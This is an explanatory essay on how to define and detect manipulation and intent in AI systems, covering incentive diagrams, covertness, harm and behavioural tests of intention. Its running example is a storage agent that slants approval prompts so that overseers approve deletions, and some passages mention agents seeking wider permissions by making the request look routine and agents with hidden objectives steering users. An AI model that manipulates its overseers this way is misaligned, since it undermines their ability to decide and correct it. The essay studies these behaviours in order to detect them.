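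Klenk leaves open whose motives count. He points out that a function or purpose may be easier to attribute to companies and artificial agents than an intention. But the function a product's designers planned can differ from the one training selected, as it does after the programming error. The function training selected better predicts which wording the agent will use next. To judge the vendor, we also need to know what it checked before release. If asking 100 overseers a follow-up question would have revealed the error, the vendor's good intentions are a weak excuse for not asking.

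## Incentive, intent, covertness and harm as criteria for AI systems

An AI system may manipulate people without anyone having planned it. Klenk thinks this could become a greater threat than people who deliberately use AI to manipulate others. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask how we could recognise it, and find that existing definitions of manipulation depend on four criteria:

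- *Incentive*: whether influencing the person raises the reward, or lowers the loss, that the system receives in training.
- *Intent*: whether we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective.
- *Covertness*: how far the person is unaware of the specific ways in which the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: whether the influence leaves the person worse off.

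An earlier version of the paper combined incentive, intent and covertness into a definition, by which a system manipulates people when it behaves "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change them, and does so intentionally and covertly. The version published in October 2023 explains the difficulties with each criterion and proposes no single definition. Other researchers still cite the paper for a definition. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, cites it for a definition of manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with rational deliberation, although deliberation was not part of the earlier definition.

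### Drawing an incentive

Researchers usually analyse incentives with a *causal influence diagram*, which shows what affects what. It contains the decision an AI system makes, the reward it is trained to maximise (called its utility), and any other variables that matter. An arrow from one to another means that the first directly affects the second. If developers reward the storage agent for approvals, the simplest diagram is

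wording → answer → reward.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has one on the overseer's answer if it can affect its reward through that answer. To test for this, we imagine that the agent could choose its influence on the answer separately from all its other effects, and ask whether the choice would matter. Let *U* be the reward when the agent uses its best wording. Let *U*′ be the reward if everything stayed the same except that the overseer answered as they would have under some other wording. There is an incentive if, given what the agent can observe and for every policy that earns the most reward,

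E[*U*′] ≠ E[*U*].

If each approval is worth one point, the agent's best wording is A ("97% of these archives will never be needed"), which earns 0.7 points on average. If overseers saw A but answered as they would to B ("3% of these archives will be needed"), the average would drop to 0.5. The averages differ, so the agent has an incentive to control the overseers' answer. If the developers instead gave one point for every question asked, both averages would be 1 and the incentive would disappear.

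Developers can often identify possible control incentives without the numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to the reward through that variable. The path shows only that an incentive is possible. If A and B both got 60 approvals out of 100, the diagram could have the same arrows, but the agent would gain nothing by choosing one over the other.

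The same test applies to a social media system that earns reward for clicks. The posts it shows affect users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. For example, emotional users may be easier to predict, which would make it worthwhile to show upsetting posts. Controlling the opinions users held before they arrived would also increase the system's reward, but it can't do this, so it has no control incentive on them. Everitt and colleagues note that an overseer's behaviour can be a target in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that an advanced AI system might manipulate its overseer to obtain reward.

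The incentive criterion excludes side effects that don't affect the reward. Wording A might also make overseers think more highly of the storage software, but the agent has no incentive to improve their opinion if it doesn't change the reward.

A system can have an incentive to influence an answer without having an incentive to slant the question, because a clear explanation can also change the answer. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender system that can show users either what they like or something addictive. Users watch in both cases, so the system earns the same reward. It has an incentive to get people to watch, but no incentive to prefer the addictive content. Carroll and colleagues mention a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. It would be useless if it did not pursue its incentive to change what students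 believe.

A more detailed diagram could separate what an overseer understands from what draws the overseer's attention. Both would lie on a path from the wording to the reward, so the diagram would allow both an incentive to inform the overseer and an incentive to distract them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives, so a developer could not use it to learn which of the two is stronger. The developer can also choose the wrong variables. Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI system may represent the world in categories people don't use, and could then be influencing something that is missing from the developer's diagram.

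### Missed incentives and borrowed wording

An agent may not act on an incentive if it has had too little training or data, has too little capacity, or is unlucky. In the simplified model of training from the previous section, the agent starts by using both wordings equally often, and each round multiplies the odds of using A rather than B by 1.4. An agent that starts by using A for only 1% of its questions has the same incentive, but it still uses A only about 5% of the time after five rounds and 23% after ten. If it never tries A, it can't learn that A gets more approvals.

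The reverse also happens, because a system can learn slanted wording by imitation. Language models first learn to predict text written by people, who often write to get their way. Suppose a model is trained on old maintenance requests, 80% of which gave the share of files that nobody would need. A good imitator would phrase its own requests that way about 80% of the time. Its training loss depends only on how well it predicts the words, and no overseer answers anything during this training. No path from the wording to the loss therefore passes through an overseer's answer, so the model has no control incentive on that answer. When the model later sends A to real overseers, 70 out of 100 still approve. The administrators who wrote the old requests may have chosen the wording because it worked, in which case the model has learned their tactic without having their incentive.

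An agent's instructions can have a similar effect to rewards in training. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave conversational agents hidden objectives. The agents could steer users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions even when the agents weren't told which tactics to use. Someone who checked only the training rewards could miss an objective in an agent's instructions.

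In an earlier version of their paper, Carroll and colleagues concluded that an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Their most extreme case was an untrained system whose random initial settings happened to make it change people's beliefs covertly and systematically, in a way that reflected reasoning about their mental states. Such a system was never trained to increase a reward, but its behaviour still looks manipulative.

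### Intent and "as if"

Because of the words "as if", the earlier definition covered both this untrained system and systems whose training is unknown to the investigator.

The requirement of intent is meant to exclude accidents. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try wordings with unknown effects, and without this requirement a single random use of A could count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues want to separate such chance events from systematic influence that serves some further result. They stress that "intent" here implies nothing about an AI system's mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for building safe systems.

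Carroll and colleagues' sense of intent can apply even to a *lookup table*, a program that only reads its responses off a list. They count a table as manipulative if its recommendations covertly influence everyone who uses it, across many settings. If it influences one person in one setting and otherwise behaves randomly, they think it probably isn't manipulative.

Carroll and colleagues draw this line because any behaviour maximises some objective. We can always "explain" why an agent sent A by inventing a reward of 1 for sending A and 0 for everything else. They suggest considering only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. "Get approvals" is a short description of an agent that has slanted a thousand different questions. If the agent had slanted only one of the thousand, the objective would have to single out that one, and would be little shorter than a record of what the agent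 did.

Two equally short descriptions can still fit the same evidence. "State the larger percentage" and "get approvals" both predict wording A, but their predictions differ when 80% of a batch will be needed. An agent following the first rule would report the 80%, while an agent seeking approvals would probably mention the 20% that nobody needs.

Tarsney objects that "as if" brings back most of the difficulties of attributing intentions to AI systems. A system's behaviour as a whole might fit no coherent set of incentives and still push people in a consistent direction. For example, a storage agent might slant questions about archives towards deletion, slant questions about backups towards caution, and ask about software updates neutrally. No simple objective explains all three, but overseers still approve too many deletions. Ward and colleagues also find it unclear what it means to act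 as if pursuing an incentive. They instead propose a formal definition of intention, which is tested by looking for the same path on a diagram as for a control incentive.

The point about accidents is a reason to require more than a single effect, but it doesn't answer Tarsney, because a developer could exclude accidents more simply by counting an agent as manipulative only if it regularly slants its questions. This test would exclude one random use of A without mentioning objectives. But it would include an agent that copies a slanted figure from its software every day, and anyone who thinks that agent is innocent will still want to require intent.

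*Alignment of Language Agents* leaves intent out of its definition of manipulation, which requires that the person's response benefits the system and results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody knew how to define mathematically what it means for an AI system to try to do something. They also cite Baron's view that even human manipulators need not be aware of an intent to manipulate.

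Their approach comes from biology. Biologists can call an animal's signal deceptive because of how the receiver responds and who benefits, without deciding what the signalling animal believes. They have to estimate the benefit in terms of evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure, whereas AI developers choose the training objective themselves.

Kenton and colleagues are particularly concerned that an agent could manipulate people by influencing them to give it better feedback or by persuading whoever controls its permissions to give it more freedom. For example, the storage agent could use an approval prompt to gain more freedom by asking for standing permission to delete archives and wording the request so that the change seemed routine.

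### What the overseer has to be unaware of

Carroll and colleagues made covertness a requirement for manipulation in their earlier version, reasoning that someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded. They classed influence that succeeds against a person's explicit refusal as coercion. Nagging fits this scheme badly. Parents who give in to it know about the pressure and never agreed to it, but few people would say their child had coerced them.

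Another difficulty is that people can know about one part of an influence and not another. An overseer who sees wording A might be unaware of any of the following:

- *The wording's pull.* A makes the overseer more likely to approve than another statement of the same fact would.
- *The unasked alternatives.* The agent could have asked B.
- *The training.* The developers rewarded the agent for approvals.

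Telling the overseer about one of these may leave the others hidden. The notice "This agent was trained to get approvals" reveals the training but not how it affected this question. Showing A and B together reveals the alternative, but an overseer might read both and still give the 97% too much weight. An overseer who reads a general warning about framing effects learns that wording can influence judgment, but not how strong the influence is in this case.

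*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them. By that definition, A would no longer be manipulation if a notice fully disclosed the agent's objective, even if 70 overseers still approved. If the purpose is to protect the overseer's decision, awareness of the influence matters most, because it gives the overseer a chance to correct for it.

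Covertness is also hard to measure. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed an AI system influencing them, but people may be wrong about how the system works. They also tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, so "Did the wording influence you?" could produce false reports of awareness. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand the system as a rough substitute. But even designers don't fully understand how complex models behave, and they would struggle to explain a tactic they hadn't noticed.

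In the archive example, 20 of the 100 overseers who answer under A would have answered differently under B. If researchers asked all 100 whether the wording had changed their answer and exactly 20 said yes, the overseers would seem perfectly aware of its effect, but those 20 might not be the ones it affected. The researchers could not easily check, because answering one question could influence an overseer's answer to the other.

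### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

The main reason to identify manipulation is to prevent harm, but Carroll and colleagues do not think influence has to be harmful to be manipulative. When a country makes organ donation the default and lets people opt out, many more people are registered as donors. This may be a beneficial manipulation, although one could argue that it harms people by overriding their deliberation.

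Calculating harm requires a comparison. The simplest is with how the person was before they used the system, but people change without being manipulated, and a news service is supposed to change what they believe. A better method estimates how they would have changed without the system. But some people would have become more politically polarised anyway, and this method would treat that polarisation as normal. "Without the system" is also ambiguous. For a social media feed, it could mean posts in order of time, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Carroll and colleagues think deciding which changes are harmful will be politically contentious in realistic cases.

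A cautious alternative is to call all intentional influence manipulative, whether or not it does harm. Under this rule, the system that orders maths exercises would count as manipulative even if its students had agreed to let it influence them. Carroll and colleagues consider this rule easier to justify when the stakes are high, because missing a harmful influence then does more damage.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides harm into two kinds. *Process harm* is the harm in how someone is influenced, such as damage to their ability to decide for themselves. *Outcome harm* results from what they come to believe or do. On this view, manipulation always does process harm and rational persuasion does not, but either can lead to outcome harm. For example, good arguments might persuade someone to give a child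 a nutritious meal when nobody knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

Wording A can produce the opposite combination. Under Tarsney's definition, nothing is wrong if the wording leads an overseer, for a poor reason, to a decision they would endorse anyway. El-Sayed and colleagues could still say the question harmed the overseer's decision-making.

They concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes vary between people. Advice to count calories may help one person reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. A developer can assess how a system persuades people without knowing who will read its advice. Manipulative methods also make bad outcomes more likely, since they leave people less able to make an informed choice.

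El-Sayed and colleagues call an AI system's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do.
2. It works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to make people's decision-making worse or less their own.

The definition requires neither intent nor covertness. It also depends on an output's likely effect, so an output can be manipulative even if it doesn't affect a particular reader.

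They discuss framing directly, using survival and mortality rates as an example. They class it as a way of altering the setting in which people choose, and rank its risk of process harm below that of deception and above that of personalisation, although they say the ordering is inexact. Every conversation has to arrange information in some way, and they consider only some arrangements manipulative, such as those that use a bias to distract people from the most relevant facts. Wording A arguably does this by drawing attention away from the 3%.

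*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* turns the distinction into two measurements. For process harm, the researchers counted how often a model's responses contained any of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. For outcome harm, they used changes in participants' beliefs and actions as a stand-in. None of the eight cues covers a true percentage stated favourably, so wording A would score zero on the first measure. The second could detect the 20 more approvals that A gets than B, but it would not show whether those approvals were mistakes.

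### The criteria applied to wording A

The table applies the criteria to four agents that send wording A. The first learned A because training rewarded approvals. The second tries A at random during the same kind of training. The third imitates old maintenance requests, and the fourth copies a figure from its software and gets the same reward whatever the overseer answers. In each case, the wording distracts the overseers from the 3%, and they don't notice its influence.

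The last two rows differ for the second and third agents. The definition of manipulation in *Alignment of Language Agents* covers the random trial because the agent benefits from a yes, but Carroll and colleagues would exclude it as an accident. The imitator gets no benefit in training, but Carroll and colleagues' earlier definition could still include it if its questions were slanted so consistently that they looked planned.

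| Criterion or definition | Learned A from approvals | Tries A at random | Imitates old requests | Copies its software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to affect the answer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Intent, as Carroll and colleagues use the word | Yes | No | Only if its questions show a consistent pattern | No |
| What is hidden from the overseer | The pull, the alternatives and the reward for approvals | The pull, the alternatives and the reward for approvals | The pull and the alternatives | The pull and the alternatives |
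| Process harm, as El-Sayed and colleagues define it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk of outcome harm: approvals that overseers would reject if fully briefed | At least 30 in 100 | At least 30 in 100 | At least 30 in 100 | At least 30 in 100 |
| Manipulation under Carroll and colleagues' earlier definition | Yes | No | Possibly | No |
| Manipulation under *Alignment of Language Agents* | Yes | Yes | No | No |

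## Formal tests of what a trained agent intends

An intent-based account of manipulation is useful for AI only if someone can find out what an agent was aiming at. Tarsney avoids relying on intentions because he thinks they are too hard to establish in AI systems. But several computer scientists have defined intention without making any claim about a mind, by asking whether the agent would have made the same choice if a particular outcome were going to happen anyway.

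### Direct and indirect intent

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes an English judge who told jurors that they could not look inside a man's head and had to infer his intent from what he did and said. Ashton thinks an algorithm's intent may be easier to judge, because investigators can inspect the algorithm. But inspection may reveal little about intent, since some systems learn which actions score well without explicitly predicting what those actions will lead to.

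Ashton's definitions follow English and American law, which recognises two kinds of intent. *Direct intent* is acting to bring about an outcome, either as an end or as a means. *Indirect intent*, also called oblique intent, is acting for some other purpose while foreseeing the outcome as almost certain. In the standard example, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He directly intends the payout, and also the explosion, because it is his means of getting the money. The passengers' deaths gain him nothing, but he knows they will die if the bomb explodes, so he indirectly intends to kill them, which can be enough for murder in England.

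A person can have either kind of intent even when their plan is unlikely to succeed. An assassin who shoots from very far away still directly intends to hit the target. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, imagines that the bomb on the plane has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but Ashton still counts their deaths as indirectly intended because they are almost certain to die if the plan works.

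Ashton proposes that an agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It is able to observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, its action can cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, or another available action was, by its own estimate, less likely to cause it.

The second half of condition 4 is meant to cover cases such as someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head and then denies wanting to hurt them. Taken literally, though, it counts many side effects as directly intended. The man with the bomb could have gone shopping instead, which was less likely to kill anyone, so he would directly intend the deaths after all. Or suppose an agent chose wording A only because it was short, while predicting that A would get 70 approvals and B would get 50. It would meet all four conditions for directly intending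 the approvals. To separate an agent's reasons from the side effects it foresaw, we need to know whether the outcome affected its choice.

### Taking away a reason

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) offer a test of what an agent intends in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe an agent by its beliefs about what causes what and by a *utility function*, which scores each possible outcome by how much the agent prefers it. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected score. Roughly, the agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

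This rough test fails when an agent has several reasons for an action. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. If Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing, he intends to kill only Rufus. But if each death is worth 50, Louis would still plant the bomb even if one of them were certain to die anyway, because it would kill the other. The rough test therefore implies that he intends neither death.

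Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test sets of outcomes. An agent that does *a* intends to affect the outcomes in a set *O* if

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′, with *O* as it would be after *a*)

and no smaller part of *O* satisfies the same inequality. EU is expected utility, and *a*′ is an alternative from a chosen comparison group. Guaranteeing both deaths removes Louis's reason to plant the bomb, while guaranteeing only one does not, so he intends both.

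The result can depend on which alternatives the action is compared with. Suppose someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. But he intends only to impress her if the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, because he would have earned the money either way.

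Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends a particular result only if it is the best one the agent thinks its action could produce. They concede that this sounds wrong for gambles, since we would say that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes, rather than intends, to win the jackpot. Ashton points out that an agent may be satisfied with a good outcome that isn't the best. He also notes that the calculation can require utilities for impossible situations, such as an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded.

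### Ward and colleagues' definition

Ward and colleagues keep the basic idea but repair the part about particular results. In their simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he could get the money without starting the fire, he would have no reason to start it, so he intended to get the money. If leaving the garage alone would also destroy the car, he would still prefer to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. The definition therefore covers direct intent but not indirect intent.

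It also covers the means to a goal. A robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist being switched off before the coffee is ready. If any of these steps were guaranteed to happen anyway, the robot could skip it.

The full definition applies to an agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing what to do in each situation. An agent intends an outcome in a situation if three conditions hold:

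1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes *Y* that the policy produces in a set of situations *W*, and *W* includes this situation.
2. Some alternative policy would be at least as good for the agent if it also produced *Y* in *W*.
3. No smaller choice of *Y* or *W* would make the alternative as good. Ward and colleagues call such sets *subset-minimal*.

The second condition is the inequality

E[*U* under the chosen policy] ≤ E[*U* under the alternative, with *Y* fixed in *W*].

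The third condition excludes side effects from the set of intended outcomes. In one example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and the charity also signs her up for its newsletter. If the three benefits were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she would have no reason to give, so the newsletter is not one of the outcomes she intends.

The condition also keeps lucky outcomes from counting as intended. Suppose a recommender system earns reward whenever a video plays. Its best possible outcome is a user who falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the system intends people to watch only when they are asleep, because that is the best result. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it never intends this, because the video would have kept playing whatever it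 recommended. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision actually caused it.

An agent can intend an outcome, or have a control incentive over it, only if the causal influence diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision through that outcome to its utility. But intention depends on why this agent chose its policy, while a control incentive depends on what the best policies would gain from controlling the outcome. An undertrained agent could therefore have an incentive to win approvals and still choose its wording for some other reason.

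### The test applied to the archive example

Suppose every overseer who approves under B ("3% of these archives will be needed") also approves under A ("97% of these archives will never be needed"). Then 50 of the 100 overseers approve either way, 20 approve only under A, and 30 refuse either way. An agent has chosen A, and we want to know whether it did so to get approvals.

The answer depends on its utility. The table gives three possibilities, counting an approval as 1 and each word as −0.01. The word counts are assumed to be 10 for A and 14 for B, although B as printed is one word shorter than A.

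| What the utility counts | A | B | B with A's approvals guaranteed | B with A's length guaranteed | B with both guaranteed | What the agent intends by choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Approval |
| Brevity only | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.10 | Brevity |
| Approval and brevity | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Both |

If the agent cares only about approval, A loses its whole advantage once B is guaranteed the same approvals, so the agent intends the approvals. If the agent cares only about brevity, that guarantee changes nothing, and the approvals are a side effect. An agent that cares about both intends both, like Louis. A scores 0.60, while B scores 0.56 with A's approvals guaranteed, 0.40 with A's length guaranteed, and 0.60 with both. With the real word counts, B would score 0.61 once its approvals were guaranteed,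 and approval alone would explain the choice.

The test also shows which approvals the agent intends. To make B as good as A for the agent that wants only approvals, we need to change only the answers of the 20 overseers who approve with A but refuse with B. The agent therefore intends those 20 approvals and not the other 50, which it would get with either wording. If we compare A with not asking at all, it intends all 70. The formal test thus still depends on the choice of baseline that made it unclear whether A manipulates 30 overseers or 20.

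The brevity agent does not directly intend any approvals, but it may intend some indirectly. For one overseer picked at random, the probability of approval under A is 70%, which is far from certain. But the agent has a 20% chance of changing each overseer's answer, so after asking 20 of them it has a 99% chance of having changed at least one. If it can predict this, it indirectly intends to change someone's answer, though not any particular person's.

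An agent can also intend to influence someone without intending to mislead them. In an example from Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2023), one submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield to another, but noise corrupts the message. The sender intended to influence where the other submarine went, but not to give it a false belief.

Suppose A works by drawing attention away from the 3%, so that the diagram becomes

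wording → attention → answer → reward.

If overseers who read B were guaranteed to pay as little attention to the 3% as those who read A, B would also get 70 approvals. An agent that knows how A works therefore intends the distraction as a means to the approvals, while an agent that has learned only that A gets more approvals has no variable for attention in its model and intends only the approvals. We can thus tell when an agent that picks A also aims to make the overseer's reasoning fall short, as Renzo's account requires.

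The result of such a test also depends on how we choose the variables in the causal model, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show with a runaway trolley. Someone diverts the trolley onto a side track, where hitting a man stops it before it can kill five others. If the model treats the hit and the man's death as separate variables, the person intended to hit him but not to kill him, whereas if one variable covers both, the person intended his death.

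### Inferring intention from behaviour

So far we have assumed that we know what the agent wants and believes. We usually don't know this about real systems, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Instead of comparing utilities, an observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If the agent does, and no smaller change to the environment would have had the same effect, it behaviourally intended that outcome.

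They prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree under two conditions:

- The agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility however the observer changes the environment.
- It prefers its original policy to the alternative only when the original earns strictly more.

The second condition matters for the storage agent. If B is guaranteed to get the approvals that A would get, the two wordings are equally good for an agent that wants only approvals. The agent could keep using A out of habit, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it hadn't been after approvals. In the simplified model of training used earlier, this guarantee would leave the odds of using A the same from round to round, so an agent that uses A 97% of the time would continue to do so.

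A tester could break the tie by rewarding B slightly more. Suppose B earned 5% more than A once the approvals were guaranteed. After ten more rounds of training, the agent would still use A about 95% of the time, and it would need about 69 rounds to use both equally often. The tester would have to keep training the agent long enough and check that the bonus alone, without the guarantee, did not make it switch.

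Robust optimality is a stronger assumption, because an agent cannot respond to a guarantee that it doesn't know about or has never learned to use. The assumption has some support. *General agents contain world models* (2025) summarises a proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. For such an agent, a change in behaviour is good evidence of what it was trying to do. For less adaptable systems, the behavioural definition is easy to satisfy and means less. A thermostat stops heating if something else guarantees a warm room, so by this definition it intends to warm the room.

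### Tests on a game-playing agent and on GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game about collecting a coin while avoiding obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it ignored the coin and kept going to the end. Its policy didn't change when the coin was within reach, so getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for that policy. A second agent had trained on levels with coins in many places. When the coin was directly in front of it, it no longer headed for the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

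This is useful evidence because both agents would have looked the same on the original levels. The first agent's developers had rewarded it for collecting coins and could easily have assumed that this was its goal. Likewise, rewarding the storage agent for approvals would not prove that it chooses A to get them. But the CoinRun test was incomplete, because the definition requires checking every relevant combination of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues call infeasible in practice. They could not rule out that getting the coin was one of several reasons for the first agent's behavior.

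They next tried the method on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They gave it a situation, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and judged whether the meaning of its reply changed. These were demonstrations with example conversations and did not measure how often the model behaved in a certain way.

| Situation | What the researchers guaranteed | How GPT-4 responded | What they inferred |
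|---|---|---|---|
| A user thinks they are having a heart attack and asks about taking aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | It stopped urging the user to call for help and recommended aspirin, barring an allergy | It intended the user to seek medical help |
| Its instructions are to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | It stopped giving hints | It intended the user to say "banana" |
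| The same instructions | The user says "apple" | It kept hinting at a banana | It did not intend the user to say "apple" |
| The same instructions, but the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey" | The user says "monkey" | It moved on to getting "banana" | It intended "monkey" as a means |

The apple case is an important control because if any mention of a fruit had stopped the hints, the change after "banana" would have been weak evidence of an intention. A test of the storage agent would need a similar control. The tester might guarantee that overseers answer within a minute, but not that they approve, to check whether the agent abandons A only when approval is guaranteed or after any change.

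In another test, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies, puzzlingly, that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, since it stopped helping when the user already knew.

Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may have recognised what it was translating only when the added sentence named the explosive. In that case, it had not intended to teach anyone to make explosives, just as a man who accidentally runs over a pedestrian, not knowing it is his uncle, does not intend to kill his uncle. Or GPT-4 may have known from the start, and the added sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, it may have intended to provide the knowledge.

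We can't tell from the behaviour which explanation is right. An observer can guarantee an outcome in the game by moving a coin, but in a conversation the guarantee has to be given in words, which can change what the model believes or is trying to do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the attribution of intentions to language models as "very underdetermined", because researchers are often unsure of both the models' goals and the models' beliefs. Telling the storage agent "the overseer will approve whatever you ask" is therefore a worse test than arranging the approvals and letting the agent learn about them from the results.

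### What behaviour leaves undecided

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that we often cannot determine what an agent would do in one environment from records of what it does in another. This limits how well we can infer an agent's intentions from existing records, although doing so would take much less work than running an experiment.

They give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows that the first succeeds for 40% of its usual patients and the second for 60%. The AI must then treat patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at a certain level. Two models of the world fit all the records equally well. In one, the first treatment would succeed for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the rates would be 80% and 40%. The AI would choose the second treatment if it had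 learned the first model and the first treatment if it had learned the other, so an observer with only the records could not predict its choice.

The same problem arises if we have thousands of records of the storage agent sending A, but only to ordinary overseers whose approval was uncertain. The records may not show what the agent would have sent if approval had been guaranteed, which we need to know for the behavioural test. Bellot and colleagues find that prediction is easier when the new situation was already common in the records. The records would therefore be more useful if some overseers had routinely approved everything and the agent had had time to learn this.

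An agent may also have learned a goal that only resembles the one in its training, as the first CoinRun agent did. Bellot and colleagues show that if nothing is known about how the two goals are related, the agent's past behaviour can't be used to predict what it would choose in a new environment. If the goals usually agree, some predictions are still possible but less precise. So someone who applies the subjective test with "approval minus 0.01 per word" is testing a hypothesis about the agent's utility, which may differ from the reward the developers wrote down.

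Computer programs can carry out the whole test when nothing is hidden. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) presents a check for deception that includes computing whether one agent intends to cause another's decision. The researchers could run the check on two small games because they had specified every variable and every agent's policy. Someone investigating a deployed storage agent would have neither the overseers' exact responses nor the agent's own model of them.

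An agent's intentions can also differ from its developers'. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of a system, so that an outcome is intentional if the system was built the way it was in order to cause it. By this standard, a vendor that rewarded approvals only because they were easy to count would not intend slanted questions, even if its agent chose A to get approvals.

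Ward and colleagues' mathematics covers a single decision, and they leave agents with several separate decisions to later work. The single decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so their definition can apply to an agent that plans to ask again after each refusal, but only to the plan as a whole. For agents that act over many steps, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead calculates an *intention quotient*, which is close to 1 when an agent's behaviour gives strong evidence that it is working towards a particular state. If the recorded behaviour is too limited for a confident judgment, the method generates alternative sequences of events and checks what the agent would do in those. A graded measure suits repeated approval prompts, where one slanted question is weak evidence of an aim and a slanted question after every refusal is much stronger evidence.

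## Whether language models have intentions, and what would show it

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, we can work out what an agent intends from what it wants and believes. But philosophers disagree about whether a language model wants or believes anything. The two main arguments that it could are based on its behaviour and on what happens inside it.

### Two routes to an intention

Lederman and Mahowald define *interpretationism* as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that very simple creatures could qualify, and that the view doesn't presuppose consciousness or intelligence.

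Suppose the storage agent sends wording A ("97% of these archives will never be needed") to most overseers but switches to another wording for anyone who tends to refuse it. Saying that the agent wants approvals explains the switch in a way people can understand, which a printout of the model's numerical settings would not. Goldstein and Lederman make a similar argument in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). As Thormann summarises it, describing a model in terms of its internal calculations is like describing a person in terms of neurons, and is less useful than talking about beliefs and desires.

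Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further in *Going Whole Hog*, claiming that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" whose words reflect what it believes and desires (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes the account of desire that Cappelen and Dever use, on which a system desires something if it has enough of eight typical features. These include being disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring the thing about, taking pleasure in it, and noticing information that bears on it. The storage agent could act to get approvals and notice what affects them without feeling any pleasure.

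*Representationalists* think an intention is an internal state that has a particular content and plays the right part in causing behaviour. On this view, two agents could ask the same question when only one intends anything by it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), which tries to link a model's pursuit of goals to its internal states, likewise notes that two systems can behave identically even if only one really has a given capacity.

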